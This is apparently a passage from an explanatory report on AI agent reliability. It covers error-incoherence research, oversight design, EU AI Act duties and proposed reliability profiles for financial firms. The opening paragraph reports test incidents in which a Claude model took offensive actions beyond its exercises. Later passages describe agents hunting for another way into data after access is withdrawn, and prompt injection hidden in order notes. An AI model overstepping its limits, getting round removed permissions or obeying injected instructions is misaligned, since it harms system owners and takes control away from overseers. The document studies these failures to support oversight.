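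A model in such a test may be confused about what is real. In the four earlier incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it anyway. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions, which suggests that confusion is not the full explanation. However, the models never went beyond trying to solve their exercises, never tried to hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers such offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

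Attackers can also cause failures. Willison worries less about agents accidentally deleting the wrong files than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. If a customer could write such instructions into an order note, the revenue agent's errors would no longer be random.

### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind of failure will dominate as models improve. They divide a model's error on repeated attempts at a task into two parts:

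error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

The revenue agent should report $381,000, and in ten runs it does so eight times and reports $412,000 twice. The average is $387,200, so the bias is $6,200. In units of thousands of dollars squared, bias² is 38 and the variance is 154, so the error-incoherence is 154/(38 + 154), or 80%. An agent that reported $412,000 every time would have an error-incoherence of 0.

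Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions are also harder, so they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

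Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

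Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, combining several answers should help. When they averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The measure describes the spread of outcomes, and a directed failure that occurs only sometimes also produces spread. If we score each of the 43 security test runs as 1 when the model went out of bounds and 0 when it did not, 79% of the error is variance, even if the model pursued the same end by the same reasoning in all nine bad runs. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate as long as the agent sometimes fails, so an agent can become more "incoherent" merely by failing less often. This cannot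 explain the comparison of longer and shorter attempts, where accuracy was similar, but it complicates comparisons between weaker and stronger models.

The choice of tasks also matters, because nearly all of them had a clear correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on them. Where a training objective is wrong, they expect bias to become dominant as models grow more capable. The commercial models they tested date from 2025. Most of the current agents in *DMAIC-Bench* repeated the same invalid analysis across repeated attempts, so consistent errors have not disappeared.

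### Matching oversight to the failure

The repeated runs and votes described earlier work well against random failures, and a modest random sample gives a fair picture of those that remain.

Repeating a task can make a directed failure worse if the runs act on real systems. If each run has a 21% risk of going out of bounds, there is a 51% chance that at least one of three will, and a vote afterwards does not undo what that run did. Better defenses are enforced permissions, a monitor that checks actions as well as results, and a way to stop the run. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, restricting its authority like that of an untrusted software account, and setting rules that the agent cannot waive.

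A team can test whether an obstacle triggers a failure by blocking the task on purpose. On a test copy of its database, a retailer could withdraw its revenue agent's access to the refunds table and run the agent 50 times. The agent should report that it can't deduct refunds. If it looks for another way into the data in ten of these runs, and in none of 50 runs with normal access, the restriction is prompting the behavior. The team should then read the trajectories of runs in which the agent met an obstacle, because a random sample would seldom include them.

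A test of an agent has to count stopping as a success. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably when it detects a gap in its own reasoning and passes the case to a person. A team that scores only finished tasks rewards agents that work around a problem instead of stopping.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. An agent that totals a shop's weekly revenue would normally fall outside this class.

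Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

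The Act does not set a detection rate, a maximum workload or a number of minutes per decision. A bank could appoint a trained person with a stop button and still give her 200 decisions a day to review. Planted errors could help show whether that counts as effective oversight.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Because the timetable has been changing, the consolidated text of the law is the place to check which date applies to a company.

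### Minimum results before deployment

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specific proposal for banks and similar firms. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. The draft notes that April 2026 guidance from American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of their rules on managing model risk.

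A profile would record a testable claim that a particular agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, and with stated types of action and controls. It would include "floors", the minimum results the agent must reach. Failing a safety floor would block the profile even if the agent's average performance were high. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

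The proposal has five levels of autonomy, adapted largely from those for self-driving cars. The last column applies them to the revenue agent.

| Level | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests | A person is already doing the task | Drafts a report that an analyst sends |
| T1 | Carries out single actions on request | The person | Reloads one day's orders when asked |
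| T2 | Works through several steps, with approval for each important action | The person | Pauses before each change to the pipeline |
| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handoff | Repairs known faults and asks about new ones |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside enforced limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Reloads missing days overnight |

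According to Hsu and colleagues, the risk at T3 is the handoff, when a person who has not been following the work must suddenly take charge of it. At T2, the risk is that people approve requests by reflex, which makes their approvals meaningless. Under the proposal, evidence of this in the logs is grounds for rejecting a profile, because its claim about autonomy fails.

Evidence for a profile could come from the firm's records, from tests in the firm's own environment, or from an independent assessor who runs the same tests. A significant change, such as a model update, a new tool or wider permissions, could void or narrow the profile.

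That condition fits what is known about agents, but it could be expensive. If a floor allowed unsafe actions in at most 0.1% of runs, the firm would need the 3,000 clean runs calculated earlier, and possibly another 3,000 after each model update. Firms would have a reason to keep an old version, or to define their floors loosely enough to pass. The proposal is still a working draft, and its value will depend on how strict the floors are and who checks them.
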